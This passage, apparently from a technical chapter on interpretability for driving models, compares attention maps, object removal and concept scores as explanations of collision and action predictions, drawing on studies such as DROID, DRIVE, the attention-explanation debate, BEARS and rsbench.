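| Object attention | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Pixel attention with masking test | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Object removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

"Object attention" picks the road user with the highest attention weight. "Pixel attention with masking test", adapted from Kim and Canny's method, discards detected objects that receive very little attention, masks the others one at a time and picks the one whose masking has the largest effect.

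Object removal did best in every column of the table, but this is only indirect evidence about faithfulness. The correct answer in this test is the reason the human driver stopped, which may not be the reason the network predicted a stop. In one failure that Li and colleagues show, the driver wanted to turn right and stopped for a car, but the method picked a white pickup truck. They attribute this to the network misjudging where the driver was going. If they are right, the method may have correctly identified what the network responded to, but its answer still counts as an error in the table.

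The boxes are biased toward nearby objects. *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021), a follow-up by the same team, reports that annotators marked the closest object of the type recorded as the cause. Always picking the nearest vehicle might therefore score well, especially in congestion, where the cause is usually the car in front. The table does not include this method as a baseline.

The rows also come from different networks, trained differently. For object removal, the team took scenes in which the driver kept going, hid a random road user and trained the network to still predict "Go". Without this extra training, the same method scored 34.4, 18.9, 24.7 and 79.7, which is worse than pixel attention with the masking test in every column but congestion. Much of the advantage therefore came from the training. Object attention's very low score of 8.9 in congestion also depends on the network, since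 the method scored 40.7 when the team rebuilt it on another network for *DROID*.

The results also depended on how an object was hidden. With a simpler version of the network, blanking out the pixels gave 13.5 for crossing pedestrians and 82.6 for congestion, while partial convolutions gave 19.3 and 77.3.

The extra training may also have taught the network that a hidden region means "Go", because hidden regions appeared only in scenes with that label. Hiding anything would then raise the "Go" score, and hiding a larger region might raise it more. Nearby objects leave the largest holes and are also the ones annotators marked, so this flaw would improve the results in the table. Hiding an equally large patch of empty road would test for it, but neither paper reports doing this. The flaw can't fully explain the results, since object removal still did much better than random choice without the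 extra training.

### When more than one cause is enough

Removing one object at a time can miss a cause when a scene contains two reasons to stop. Li and colleagues describe a driver waiting behind a stationary car at a red light. The annotators name the car as the cause, but the driver would still have to wait for the light if the car were removed. A network that responded correctly to both the car and the light would keep predicting "Stop", and the car would appear to have no influence.

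The invented scores below show how a model might combine two hazards. In the middle column, either hazard alone gives a high "Stop" score, while in the last column the score is high only when both are present.

| Hazards left in the video | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the first | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Only the second | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

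Together the hazards account for 0.80 of the score in both columns. But if a tester removes them one at a time, each appears to contribute nothing in the middle column and the full 0.80 in the last. A zero therefore shows that the model didn't need that object in that scene, but the model may still have used it.

The selection rule can hide this problem because it always picks the object with the highest "Go" score, even when the scores are 0.11 and 0.10. A tester should report the size of the change as well as the object's name. If every change is tiny, either several things were each enough to produce the score, or its cause wasn't on the list. Li and colleagues considered only vehicles and pedestrians, so their method could never identify a traffic light as the cause. A still background could also be enough for a network to predict "Stop" if the car with the camera has already stopped.

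Removing road users in groups would reveal causes that are each enough to produce the prediction without the other. With 20 road users there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. *DROID* needs about 0.15 seconds per removal on a graphics card of its time, so all the pairs would take about 29 seconds and all the groups almost two days. Testing pairs is practical for a developer studying one false alarm, but not for a warning system on the road. A compromise is to remove random groups, similar to what RISE does with image regions, so that both causes sometimes disappear together.

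The opposite failure occurred in a scene with several people crossing the road. The "Go" score rose sharply whichever pedestrian the program hid, even though the driver would still have had to stop for the others. Li and colleagues suspected that partial convolutions also weaken the features of objects next to the hidden one, such as the other pedestrians, because each feature in the deeper layers depends on a wide area of the image.

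To check this, they painted over the pedestrians by hand, one at a time, and ran the same network without hiding anything from the convolutions. The "Go" scores were lower, as they had expected. They call this proof of their suspicion but add that it needs more study. They tested only one scene. The result also fits the other possibility, that the network had learned to associate hidden regions with "Go", because a painted image has no hidden regions.

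Li and colleagues note that the original result looked right at first glance because it assigned a high risk to everyone in front of the car. A reviewer judging by appearance would probably have accepted it.

### Comparing attention and removal in the same model

*DROID* provides a fairer comparison because it applies both methods to a single network that covers all four situations. The network receives almost seven seconds of video and represents each road user as a node in a graph. These nodes send information to a node for the driver's own car, and softmax weights determine how much each one contributes. One method picks the road user with the largest weight, and the other picks the one whose removal most raises the "Go" score.

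Averaged over the overlap thresholds, attention scored 25.0 for crossing vehicles, 9.6 for crossing pedestrians, 18.7 for parked vehicles and 57.4 for congestion. Removal scored 32.5, 12.9, 28.4 and 57.5. At the loosest threshold, where the boxes must overlap by half, the percentages correspond to these numbers of frames:

| Correct choices | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
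|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weight | 88 of 311 | 11 of 84 | 30 of 136 | 65 of 99 |
| Object removal | 115 of 311 | 13 of 84 | 48 of 136 | 66 of 99 |

Li and colleagues conclude that removal is significantly better in all four situations. The difference is substantial for crossing and parked vehicles, but only two frames for pedestrians and one for congestion. Both methods did badly with pedestrians. The team suspects this is because detected vehicles outnumbered pedestrians by about 17 to 1, so the network learned mainly how drivers respond to vehicles.

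This is better evidence against reading attention weights as explanations, because the differences can't come from using different networks. There is also reason to expect attention to miss some causes, because the node for the driver's car has its own features, which the network computes from the whole frame. A cyclist can affect the prediction through those features even if the weight on the cyclist's node is close to zero. Removal hides the cyclist's pixels as well as the node, so it measures the effect through both routes.

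Both rows of the table measure agreement with the annotators. Testing whether the attention weights are faithful would require counting how often the road user with the largest weight is also the one whose removal has the largest effect. *DROID* doesn't report that number. The table implies only that the two methods selected different road users in at least 48 of the 630 frames.

The same idea would improve the pointing game for BADAS-2.0. If the box surrounded the road user whose removal lowers the risk score most, instead of the hazard that annotators marked, the game would test whether the map highlights what the model used. The result would depend on how well the road users were removed, and it would mean little for clips in which no single removal has much effect.

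### Replacing the attention map in a crash predictor

Altering a model's attention is easier than removing road users, because it doesn't require erasing anything from the video. Bao, Yu and Kong (2021) tried this in *DRIVE* with a model that uses dashcam video to predict accidents and where a driver will look next.

DRIVE combines two attention maps. A saliency network, which predicts where people look in an image, produces one map from the whole frame. It produces the other from a version of the frame that is sharp only around the predicted gaze point. The combined map is

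$$S = (1-\rho)\,S_{\text{frame}} + \rho\,S_{\text{gaze}}, \qquad \rho = \min(m, a),$$

where $a$ is the accident score from the previous step and $m$ is a limit that the developers choose. The second map therefore gets more weight when an accident seems likely. The model multiplies its image features by $S$, pools them over the frame and computes the next accident score from the result.

After training, Bao and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they set $S$ to 1 everywhere, which removes the attention. In the other, they replaced $S$ with $1 - S$, which makes bright areas dark and dark areas bright. Accuracy fell on both of their measures in both tests, and they concluded that the attention has a causal relationship with the predictions.

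That conclusion is right for the module as a whole, because the later layers learned from features that $S$ had already weighted and perform worse when the weighting changes. But a drop in average accuracy doesn't show that a particular map explains a particular prediction. Suppose the module helps only by suppressing the sky and the hood of the car. Removing or inverting the map would then hurt accuracy, but whether the map for a given clip peaked on a cyclist or a van would not affect the prediction, so the peak would not explain the alert.

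A more specific test is to replace each clip's map with one from another clip, or with the average of all the maps. If accuracy stayed the same with the average map, the module would be acting as a fixed filter, and the details of each map wouldn't matter. To test the explanation for a single clip, one could dim only the bright spot over the cyclist and record the change in that clip's score.

Another reason for caution is that the saliency network was trained on recordings of where people looked, and Bao and colleagues then froze it. Training on accidents could change the predicted gaze point and the mixture of the two maps, but not the network that produces them. The maps therefore largely reflect what attracts human gaze, regardless of how the rest of the model uses the underlying features. A dark area is more informative than a bright one, because multiplying by a number close to zero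 removes most of what the features there could contribute, while a bright area only lets its features through.

The team also varied the limit $m$. AUC in the table is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen accident clip higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

| Limit $m$ | AUC | Similarity to gaze (SIM) | Correlation with gaze (CC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.192 | 0.331 |
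| 0.8 | 0.726 | 0.158 | 0.226 |
| 1.0 | 0.679 | 0.112 | 0.143 |

Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.8 made the predictions more accurate but the maps less like human gaze. Raising it to 1.0 made both worse. Bao and colleagues see a strong correlation between attention and accuracy, because at each setting, adjusting the mixture to the accident score gave better results on both than keeping it fixed. At $m$ = 0.8, for instance, the fixed mixture had an AUC of 0.691 and a similarity of 0.144. Across the settings, however, the most accurate predictor did not produce the maps most like human gaze.

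Training the model to predict gaze did improve its performance. The full model had an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.619 for a version trained without that task. So human gaze can be useful for training a crash predictor even if the resulting maps don't explain its individual predictions.

### The dispute over attention in text models

Language-model researchers had already debated what such changes to attention prove. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models in which a recurrent network turns each word into a vector and an attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors. They kept the vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights.

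In one experiment, researchers shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the model's output. In another, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative movie review, the original attention highlighted the word "waste" and the altered attention highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a score of 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of 0.006.

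Shuffling the attention weights also had little effect on the prediction for many other texts, including some in which a single word had most of the weight. The main exception was recognizing diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On movie reviews, Kendall's tau was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for leaving words out. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect the recurrent network lowers agreement by mixing information between words. Late-layer tokens in a transformer have the same problem.

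Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about correlations but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand are not an explanation the model could have produced. Choosing new weights separately for every text also leaves a lot of freedom. An average movie review has 179 tokens, but the model outputs only one number for it, so many weightings give the same result, as in the null-space argument. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

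They proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the model with equal attention weights on all words. On two sets of news articles this barely lowered the F1 score (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so attention can't explain much there. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test was to train the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. They varied a lot for records without diabetes, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less remarkable.

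In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention. Its training minimized

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$ are the predictions of the new and the original model, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. TVD measures the distance between the predictions, and KL is the divergence introduced earlier for gaze maps. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the new model more for attending to different words.

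On movie reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. Yet its attention differed by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that nobody had shown a real model with the alternative weights therefore no longer applies to this kind of task. However, they also found that changing weights text by text, as Jain and Wallace had done, greatly exaggerates how easily attention can change without affecting predictions.

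The last test checked whether the weights are useful outside the model. It involved training a simple network that processes each word without its neighbors and combines the results using weights from outside that network. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
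| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than the simple network's own in every task. The imitating model's weights were much worse in all but one task, even though that model itself made good predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter.

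That is a weaker claim than faithfulness, because weights can point a second network to informative words even if the first network's output depends on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should give pause to anyone looking for the "one true, faithful" account of a prediction in attention weights. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that very different attention can accompany the same prediction, and they differ mainly on whether this disqualifies the original weights as an explanation.

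*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions whether the dispute over attention is worth settling, since developers who want a faithful ranking of inputs can use other methods designed for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, expected no resolution soon.

### What carries over to video

These experiments used recurrent networks and text, so their numbers don't apply to collision predictors, but the reasons for the results may apply even more strongly. BADAS pools 2,048 vectors, which allows more alternative weightings than 179 words do. Its attention layers also mix information between positions, so it resembles the recurrent models more than the models that process each word separately. But the weights might matter for a clip with one obvious hazard, as they did for the diabetes records, where a few words contained the evidence.

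These tests would be easy to run on other models. Nexar, for example, could shuffle the weights in the pooling step of BADAS and record the change in the risk score. If the score hardly moved for most clips, the peak of a pooling map would be weak evidence of what caused an alert. A large change would be harder to interpret, because shuffling would give the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. According to the survey, changing weights without retraining can bias an evaluation. That concern also applies to the drop in DRIVE's accuracy.

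Retraining BADAS with equal pooling weights would show whether it needs attention pooling. If average precision stayed the same, the pooling map would be a poor explanation of its predictions, although attention in earlier layers could still matter. Training the model several times from different random starting points would show how stable the maps are. If two runs predicted equally well but highlighted different road users, each map might still be accurate for its own network. To find out, developers would have to remove those road users and run both networks again.

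## Testing whether concept scores mean what their names say

Developers can overwrite a concept score as easily as an attention weight. A concept score also has a name, so people can check it against the scene much more easily than a bright patch on a heatmap. Suppose a collision predictor gives "pedestrian crossing" a score of 0.9 just before an alert. A developer has to check whether the score is high when pedestrians cross and low when they don't, and whether the risk score depends on it in the way the name suggests.

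A model can pass either check and fail the other. Even a perfectly accurate pedestrian score doesn't explain the risk score if it comes from a branch that never feeds into the risk score. The risk score might also depend heavily on a number called "pedestrian crossing" that really responds to brake lights, in which case the explanation includes a number that affects the risk score but is mislabeled.

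### Accuracy against concept labels

The most basic test compares the scores with labels that people have given the same images. Most concepts are absent from most street scenes, so plain accuracy is misleading. If pedestrians matter in 100 of 1,000 frames, a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore usually report the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

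where $TP$ counts the correct "yes" answers, $FP$ the wrong ones and $FN$ the cases the model missed. Always answering "no" gets 0. A model that finds 60 of the 100 pedestrians and raises 40 false alarms gets 0.60. The concept F1 for BDD-OIA is the average over its 21 concepts.

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog (DPL) on BDD-OIA. DPL is a neuro-symbolic predictor that applies written traffic rules to the concepts a network extracts:

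$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x).$$

The sum runs over all combinations $c$ of concepts. If the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to a pedestrian and 0.6 to a red light, and either one requires a stop, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. The action can depend on the image only through the concepts.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all concept values about equally often.

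| Model | Concept labels in training | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | No | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| DPL with entropy penalty | No | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| DPL | Yes | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| DPL with entropy penalty | Yes | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Concepts trained separately, then the rules | Yes | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| CBM-AUC | Yes | 0.708 | 0.621 |

Without concept labels, DPL predicted actions slightly better but concepts much worse. For some actions it gave every scene the same combination of concepts, as the collapsed network did in the earlier example with pedestrians and red lights. This is evidence from real driving data that models learn shortcuts when they can.

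Shortcuts don't explain all the errors. Even models trained on the concept labels reached only about 0.62, so at least some of the remaining errors come from difficult images, bad labels or the limits of the network. The averages also lack a simple baseline. Always answering "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 for a concept present in half the frames but only 0.18 for one in a tenth of them, so 0.394 can't be compared with guessing without knowing how common each concept is.

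Later results on street scenes are no better. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested the remedy that matches new images to a few labeled examples of each concept. With one labeled image per digit, it raised DPL's concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96 on an addition task with handwritten digits. With 126 labeled images on BDD-OIA, it raised concept F1 only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The method did make the network use more combinations of concepts, but the concepts in street scenes may not form the separate clusters it depends on.

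Their figure for ordinary DPL is 0.08, but the table lists 0.394 for the same method on the same dataset. The reason for the difference is unclear, so it's safer to compare concept scores within one paper than between papers.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained a standard DPL model on the labeled images. As they added more images with only action labels, its concept F1 fell sharply. Extra footage without concept labels can therefore make concept scores match their names less well.

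### What the BDD-OIA labels mean

A "pedestrian" label in BDD-OIA records that a pedestrian is a reason for the driver's action, not just that one is in the picture. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which introduced the dataset, bases its explanations on the few objects in a scene that induce an action. The dataset's images contain an average of 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles, most of which have no bearing on what the driver should do. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) lists "Obstacle: person" as a reason to stop or slow down. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a pedestrian whose sudden appearance explains a stop.

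The label therefore combines the presence of a pedestrian with the effect on the driver. Correctly detecting someone on the sidewalk counts as a false positive. To score well, a network has to determine whether the pedestrian is a reason to stop, which is already a large part of predicting the action. A network could even predict that the car should stop and then output whichever obstacle most often accompanies stopping. A high concept F1 would then partly measure how well the network predicts actions.

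Separate labels for whether a pedestrian is visible would help show what the pedestrian score measures. The developer could compare the score on frames with nobody in view, frames with people on the sidewalk, and frames with someone in the car's path. If the score were high only in the last group, "pedestrian in the way" would be a more accurate name.

Some labels are also wrong. Marconato and colleagues found that many frames where a left turn is possible have negative labels for the concepts that would permit it. Every version of DPL learned to predict those concepts as absent. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* describes removing duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations, which left 7,946 training images, less than half of the usual 16,082. A model's errors on the full set can therefore be partly due to the labels.

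### When a model is sure of a wrong concept

A wrong concept would do less harm if its score were close to 0.5, because a reader could see that the model was unsure. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence matches accuracy. Testers sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

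where group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. If a model is 95% confident in 100 predictions and 40 of them are right, the error for that group is 0.55.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports an action F1 of 0.72 but a concept F1 of 0.34 for DPL on BDD-OIA. The calibration error for all the concepts together was 0.84, meaning the model was nearly certain of concepts that were mostly wrong. On a digit task, confidence in the final prediction did not reveal this overconfidence, since it was off by only about 0.02 while confidence in the digits was off by 0.69.

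Their remedy, BEARS, trains several concept networks in turn. Each new network $t$ maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_t + \gamma_1\,\text{KL}\Big(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\,H\big(p_t(c \mid x)\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_t$ rewards correct actions. The KL term rewards concepts that differ from the average of the networks so far, and the entropy $H$ rewards uncertainty. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance. Suppose one network reports a red light for every pedestrian and another reports a pedestrian for every red light. Both predict "stop", but their average gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which correctly shows that the action labels don't distinguish the two concepts.

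On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58. Ordinary ensembles, whose members may all learn the same shortcut, reduced it only to 0.79. For the concepts behind going forward and stopping, measured as a group, BEARS reduced the error from 0.75 to 0.14.

BEARS can show where concept labels would help most, though it doesn't correct the concepts itself. In a task with colored shapes, Marconato and colleagues asked for labels on the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. When they used BEARS to measure uncertainty, 50 labels brought concept accuracy above 90%. Accuracy leveled off at around 75% when they chose objects at random or by DPL's own uncertainty. They tested this only on the shapes, so it's unknown how many labels a street scene would need.

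### Learned concepts under a new rule

If a model learned what "red light" and "pedestrian" mean, it should be able to use them under a different rule, such as the earlier example of an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) measures this ability as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying shortcuts.

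The team couldn't run this test systematically on BDD-OIA because nobody can choose which scenes appear in it, so they built SDD-OIA, a set of computer-rendered street scenes with the same actions and concepts. They tested DPL, another rule-based predictor (LTN), a concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer, an ordinary network, and a small network on top of CLIP's image vectors. They trained the models on 6,820 images under the ordinary rules, then tested them on 1,000 images under the ambulance rules.

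| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 | Action F1, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LTN | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP with a small network | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

All five got worse. Bad concepts plausibly explain the drop for DPL and LTN, because a tester can replace the old rules with the new ones and leave the concept network unchanged. The new images may also have been harder in other ways. Testing a model with accurate concepts on both sets would show how much of the drop came from the images.

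The other three models have no written rules to replace, so their results are harder to interpret. An ordinary network that learned to stop at red lights would make mistakes under the ambulance rules even if it recognized every object perfectly.

Across the five models, a higher concept F1 did not mean better performance under the new rules. The concept bottleneck model had the highest concept F1 but performed worst. The CLIP model performed best, despite having the lowest concept F1. The bottleneck model's poor result may be partly due to its linear final layer, which Bortolotti and colleagues consider too simple to compute the actions accurately. That model was also the only one trained on concept labels, which covered nine of the concepts in about 700 images.

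Another reason is that concept F1 doesn't measure the same thing for the last two models as it does for the others. Neither model outputs concepts, so the team used TCAV, which finds a direction for each concept inside a network. They counted a concept as present when a step in that direction would raise the output. But this measures how the output responds to the concept, not whether the concept is in the image. A network could detect every pedestrian and use each one to lower its score for "forward", and the team's rule would then count the pedestrians as absent. Bortolotti and colleagues raise a different concern, that TCAV can misjudge concepts that a straight boundary can't separate inside the network, even when its classifiers do well on new data.

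The rsbench suite also measures how many combinations of concepts a model uses. If $p$ is the number of different combinations it predicts and $m$ the number that occur in either the labels or the predictions, then

$$\text{Collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

In the earlier table of pedestrians and red lights, the collapsed network uses two of the four combinations and has a collapse score of 0.5. The swapped network uses all four and scores 0, the same as the correct network, so a low collapse score is no evidence that the concept names are right. DPL's collapse score on SDD-OIA was 0.86.

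A program in the suite counts the possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. For three yes-or-no concepts and a label for whether an odd number of them are "yes", it finds 24 solutions if each learned concept can depend on only one true concept. There are six ways to pair the learned concepts with the true ones, and for each pairing there are four ways to reverse an even number of concepts. With only one training example, the count rises to 192. The program works for every task in the suite except BDD-OIA.

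### Leakage

A model can get every concept right and still pass extra information to its final layer. Write $c$ for the true concepts, $\hat c$ for the scores and $y$ for the outcome. Leakage is what the scores reveal about the outcome beyond what the true concepts already reveal:

$$\text{Leakage} = I(\hat c\,;\,y \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid c, \hat c).$$

$H(y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, for someone who knows the true concepts. $H(y \mid c, \hat c)$ is the uncertainty left when that person also knows the scores.

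Suppose 200 clips all show a pedestrian crossing, and half of them end in a crash. Knowing that a pedestrian is crossing leaves one bit of uncertainty. A model gives "pedestrian crossing" a score of 0.9 in the crash clips and 0.6 in the safe ones. With a threshold of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct. But the exact value also gives away the outcome, so the leakage is one full bit. The final layer can compute

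$$z = 20\,(\hat c - 0.75),$$

which is 3 for the crash clips and −3 for the safe ones. After the usual final step, the risk scores are 0.95 and 0.05. A display would show "pedestrian crossing" as the reason for the alert, even though the same concept is present in every clip without one.

Pedestrian scores may reflect risk even if nobody intended them to. A distant pedestrian is harder to recognize and also less likely to be hit, so even a network trained only on concept labels may give lower scores to safer pedestrians. Training a network on concepts and crash prediction together also rewards it for widening the gap in scores between safer and more endangered pedestrians.

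To look for leakage, a developer can train one final layer on the scores and an identical one on the true labels, then compare them on new clips. In the invented case, the layer trained on scores would be right every time, and the one trained on labels would be right half the time. The developer can also round the scores to 0 or 1 and retrain the final layer. If performance drops a lot, the model was using the exact values.

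Both tests have limits. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as a score of 0.6 for someone half hidden behind a van. It doesn't remove all leakage either, because 21 yes-or-no scores have more than two million combinations, and a model could use incorrect combinations to encode other information. A final layer that is too simple may fail to use available information, which makes the leakage look smaller than it is.

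Leakage and reasoning shortcuts are separate problems, so developers need to test for both. If the true concepts fully determine the action, $H(y \mid c)$ is zero and nothing can leak. The network that swaps pedestrians and red lights has no leakage even though its concept names are wrong. In the crash example, all the names are right, but the leakage is as large as it can be.

Leakage can easily occur in crash prediction because a short list of concepts omits details such as exactly how fast a gap is closing or whether a driver is about to brake. Adding concepts such as "closing fast" reduces the opportunity for leakage, but only if someone labels them.

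Some models also use information outside their named concepts to make predictions. CBM-AUC had the best concept F1 on BDD-OIA, but its linear final layer also receives concepts that the network learned without labels or names. Its named concepts could be accurate even if its action predictions depended heavily on the unnamed ones. A developer could test this by setting the unnamed concepts to their average values and measuring how much the action F1 fell.

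A flexible final layer can also make wrong concepts harder to correct. On the digit task, Marconato and colleagues combined the entropy penalty with labels for some of the digits. This raised the concept F1 to 0.880 for DPL and 0.986 for LTN, but only to 0.415 for a method that predicts the sum with a separate neural layer. They think the layer's extra flexibility probably explains the lower score. The layer can learn to translate almost any set of digit readings into the right sum, even when the readings are wrong.

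These signs are indirect, and the concept F1 values for BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA don't measure leakage. But BDD-OIA has the labels needed to compare the two final layers.

### Correcting a score by hand

Concept models have a real advantage over attention maps when the final layer is linear, because anyone can work out exactly how the scores produced the output. An intervention replaces one score with its true value and computes the output again. Here is an invented risk model with three concepts:

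$$z = -3 + 3\,\hat c_{\text{pedestrian}} + 2\,\hat c_{\text{brake lights}} + 0.5\,\hat c_{\text{wet road}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

In one clip the scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The concepts contribute 0.6, 1.8 and 0.2, so $z$ is −0.4 and the risk score is 0.40. A reviewer sees that a pedestrian is crossing and changes the first score from 0.2 to 1. This raises $z$ by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, to 2.0, and the risk score to 0.88. The reviewer now knows what caused the missed alert and how much it affected the risk score, which a heatmap cannot show.

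When a linear layer computes the risk score from concept scores, correcting a concept score always changes the risk score by the weight times the change in the concept score. A developer who knows the weights therefore learns nothing new from a single correction. A more useful test is to correct the concept scores that disagree with the labels across many clips, and record how often the risk score moves toward the real outcome. If the concept scores measure what they are named after, accurate corrections should usually move the risk score in that direction.

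In a leaky model, correcting a concept score can make the prediction worse. One of the safe clips from the leakage example has a pedestrian score of 0.6 and a risk score of 0.05. The clip does show a pedestrian, so the reviewer changes 0.6 to 1. This makes $z$ equal to 20 × 0.25 = 5, and the risk score rises to 0.99. The correction was accurate, but it erased the information that made the prediction right and gave the final layer a higher value than any it had received in training.

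Replacing the score with 0.75, the average for clips with a pedestrian, avoids the extreme value. The risk score becomes 0.50, which is reasonable when the model's only information is that someone is crossing. Comparing the two replacements helps show whether the harm came from the lost information or from the unusual value.

A shortcut can make a true correction dangerous even without leakage. Suppose a car using the network with swapped concepts approaches a pedestrian on a road with no traffic light. The network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the car stops. A passenger notices the mistake and changes "red light" to 0. The concepts now describe an empty road, so the car drives on toward the pedestrian. Also changing "pedestrian" to 1 would make it stop again. Testers should therefore try corrections both one at a time and all together, since people using the system may fix only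 the error they notice.

Some concepts also depend on each other. Under the BDD-OIA rules, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. If a reviewer adds an obstacle but leaves "road clear" at 0.9, a learned final layer receives a combination that can't occur, and its output may mean very little.

Koh and colleagues did not use driving data. The driving results in this section come from comparing concepts with labels or changing the rules, not from correcting individual scores. Correcting scores in a driving model would need no new footage, because BDD-OIA already has the concept labels that a tester would substitute.

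### Random words and retrained layers

Accurate predictions from a list of named concepts don't by themselves show that the names matter. A simple control is to replace the names with random words and retrain the final layer. With CLIP, the score for a phrase depends on the direction of the phrase's vector. Random words also have vectors, so the final layer may still predict accurately from their scores.

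Suppose that image vectors have only two components, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a length of 1. The phrase "pedestrian crossing" has the vector (1, 0) and "wet road" has (0, 1). A final layer with weights 4 and 1 computes $4v_1 + v_2$. Now replace the phrases with "teapot", at (0.6, 0.8), and "Tuesday", at (0.8, −0.6). With weights of 3.2 and 2.6, the new final layer computes

$$3.2\,(0.6v_1 + 0.8v_2) + 2.6\,(0.8v_1 - 0.6v_2) = 4v_1 + v_2 .$$

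Both versions give each clip the same risk score, so no measure of prediction accuracy can distinguish them, even though one attributes an alert to a pedestrian and the other to a teapot.

The same thing happens with longer vectors whenever the list contains at least as many independent directions as the vectors have components. A common version of CLIP uses vectors with 512 components. With a list of 643 text concepts, like the one in a recent driving model, the choice of words could therefore make no difference to what a linear layer can compute.

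The random-word control is more informative when the concept list is short. A developer with 20 driving concepts can test hundreds of random 20-word lists to see how well any 20 directions would be expected to perform. Suppose the real list gets an average precision of 0.86 and 90 of 500 random lists (18%) do at least as well. This result gives little reason to think the driving vocabulary helped. TCAV's comparison with random images follows the same idea.

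Concept scores can fail this control and still be accurate. The "pedestrian crossing" score might follow real pedestrians closely even if 20 random words predict crashes just as well. But the developer can no longer cite accurate crash predictions as evidence for the names, and only concept labels can replace that evidence. The choice of control also matters, because a random word such as "hospital" may be related to certain streets, while a purely random direction may be unlike that of any phrase.

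Another control is to retrain the model and check whether its concept scores stay equally accurate. Over ten runs of DPL without concept labels on the driving dataset BDD-OIA, the standard deviation was 0.001 for action F1 and 0.062 for concept F1. The runs predicted actions almost equally well but varied more in how accurately they predicted concepts. Adding concept labels made the concepts more accurate and reduced the standard deviation of concept F1 to 0.001.

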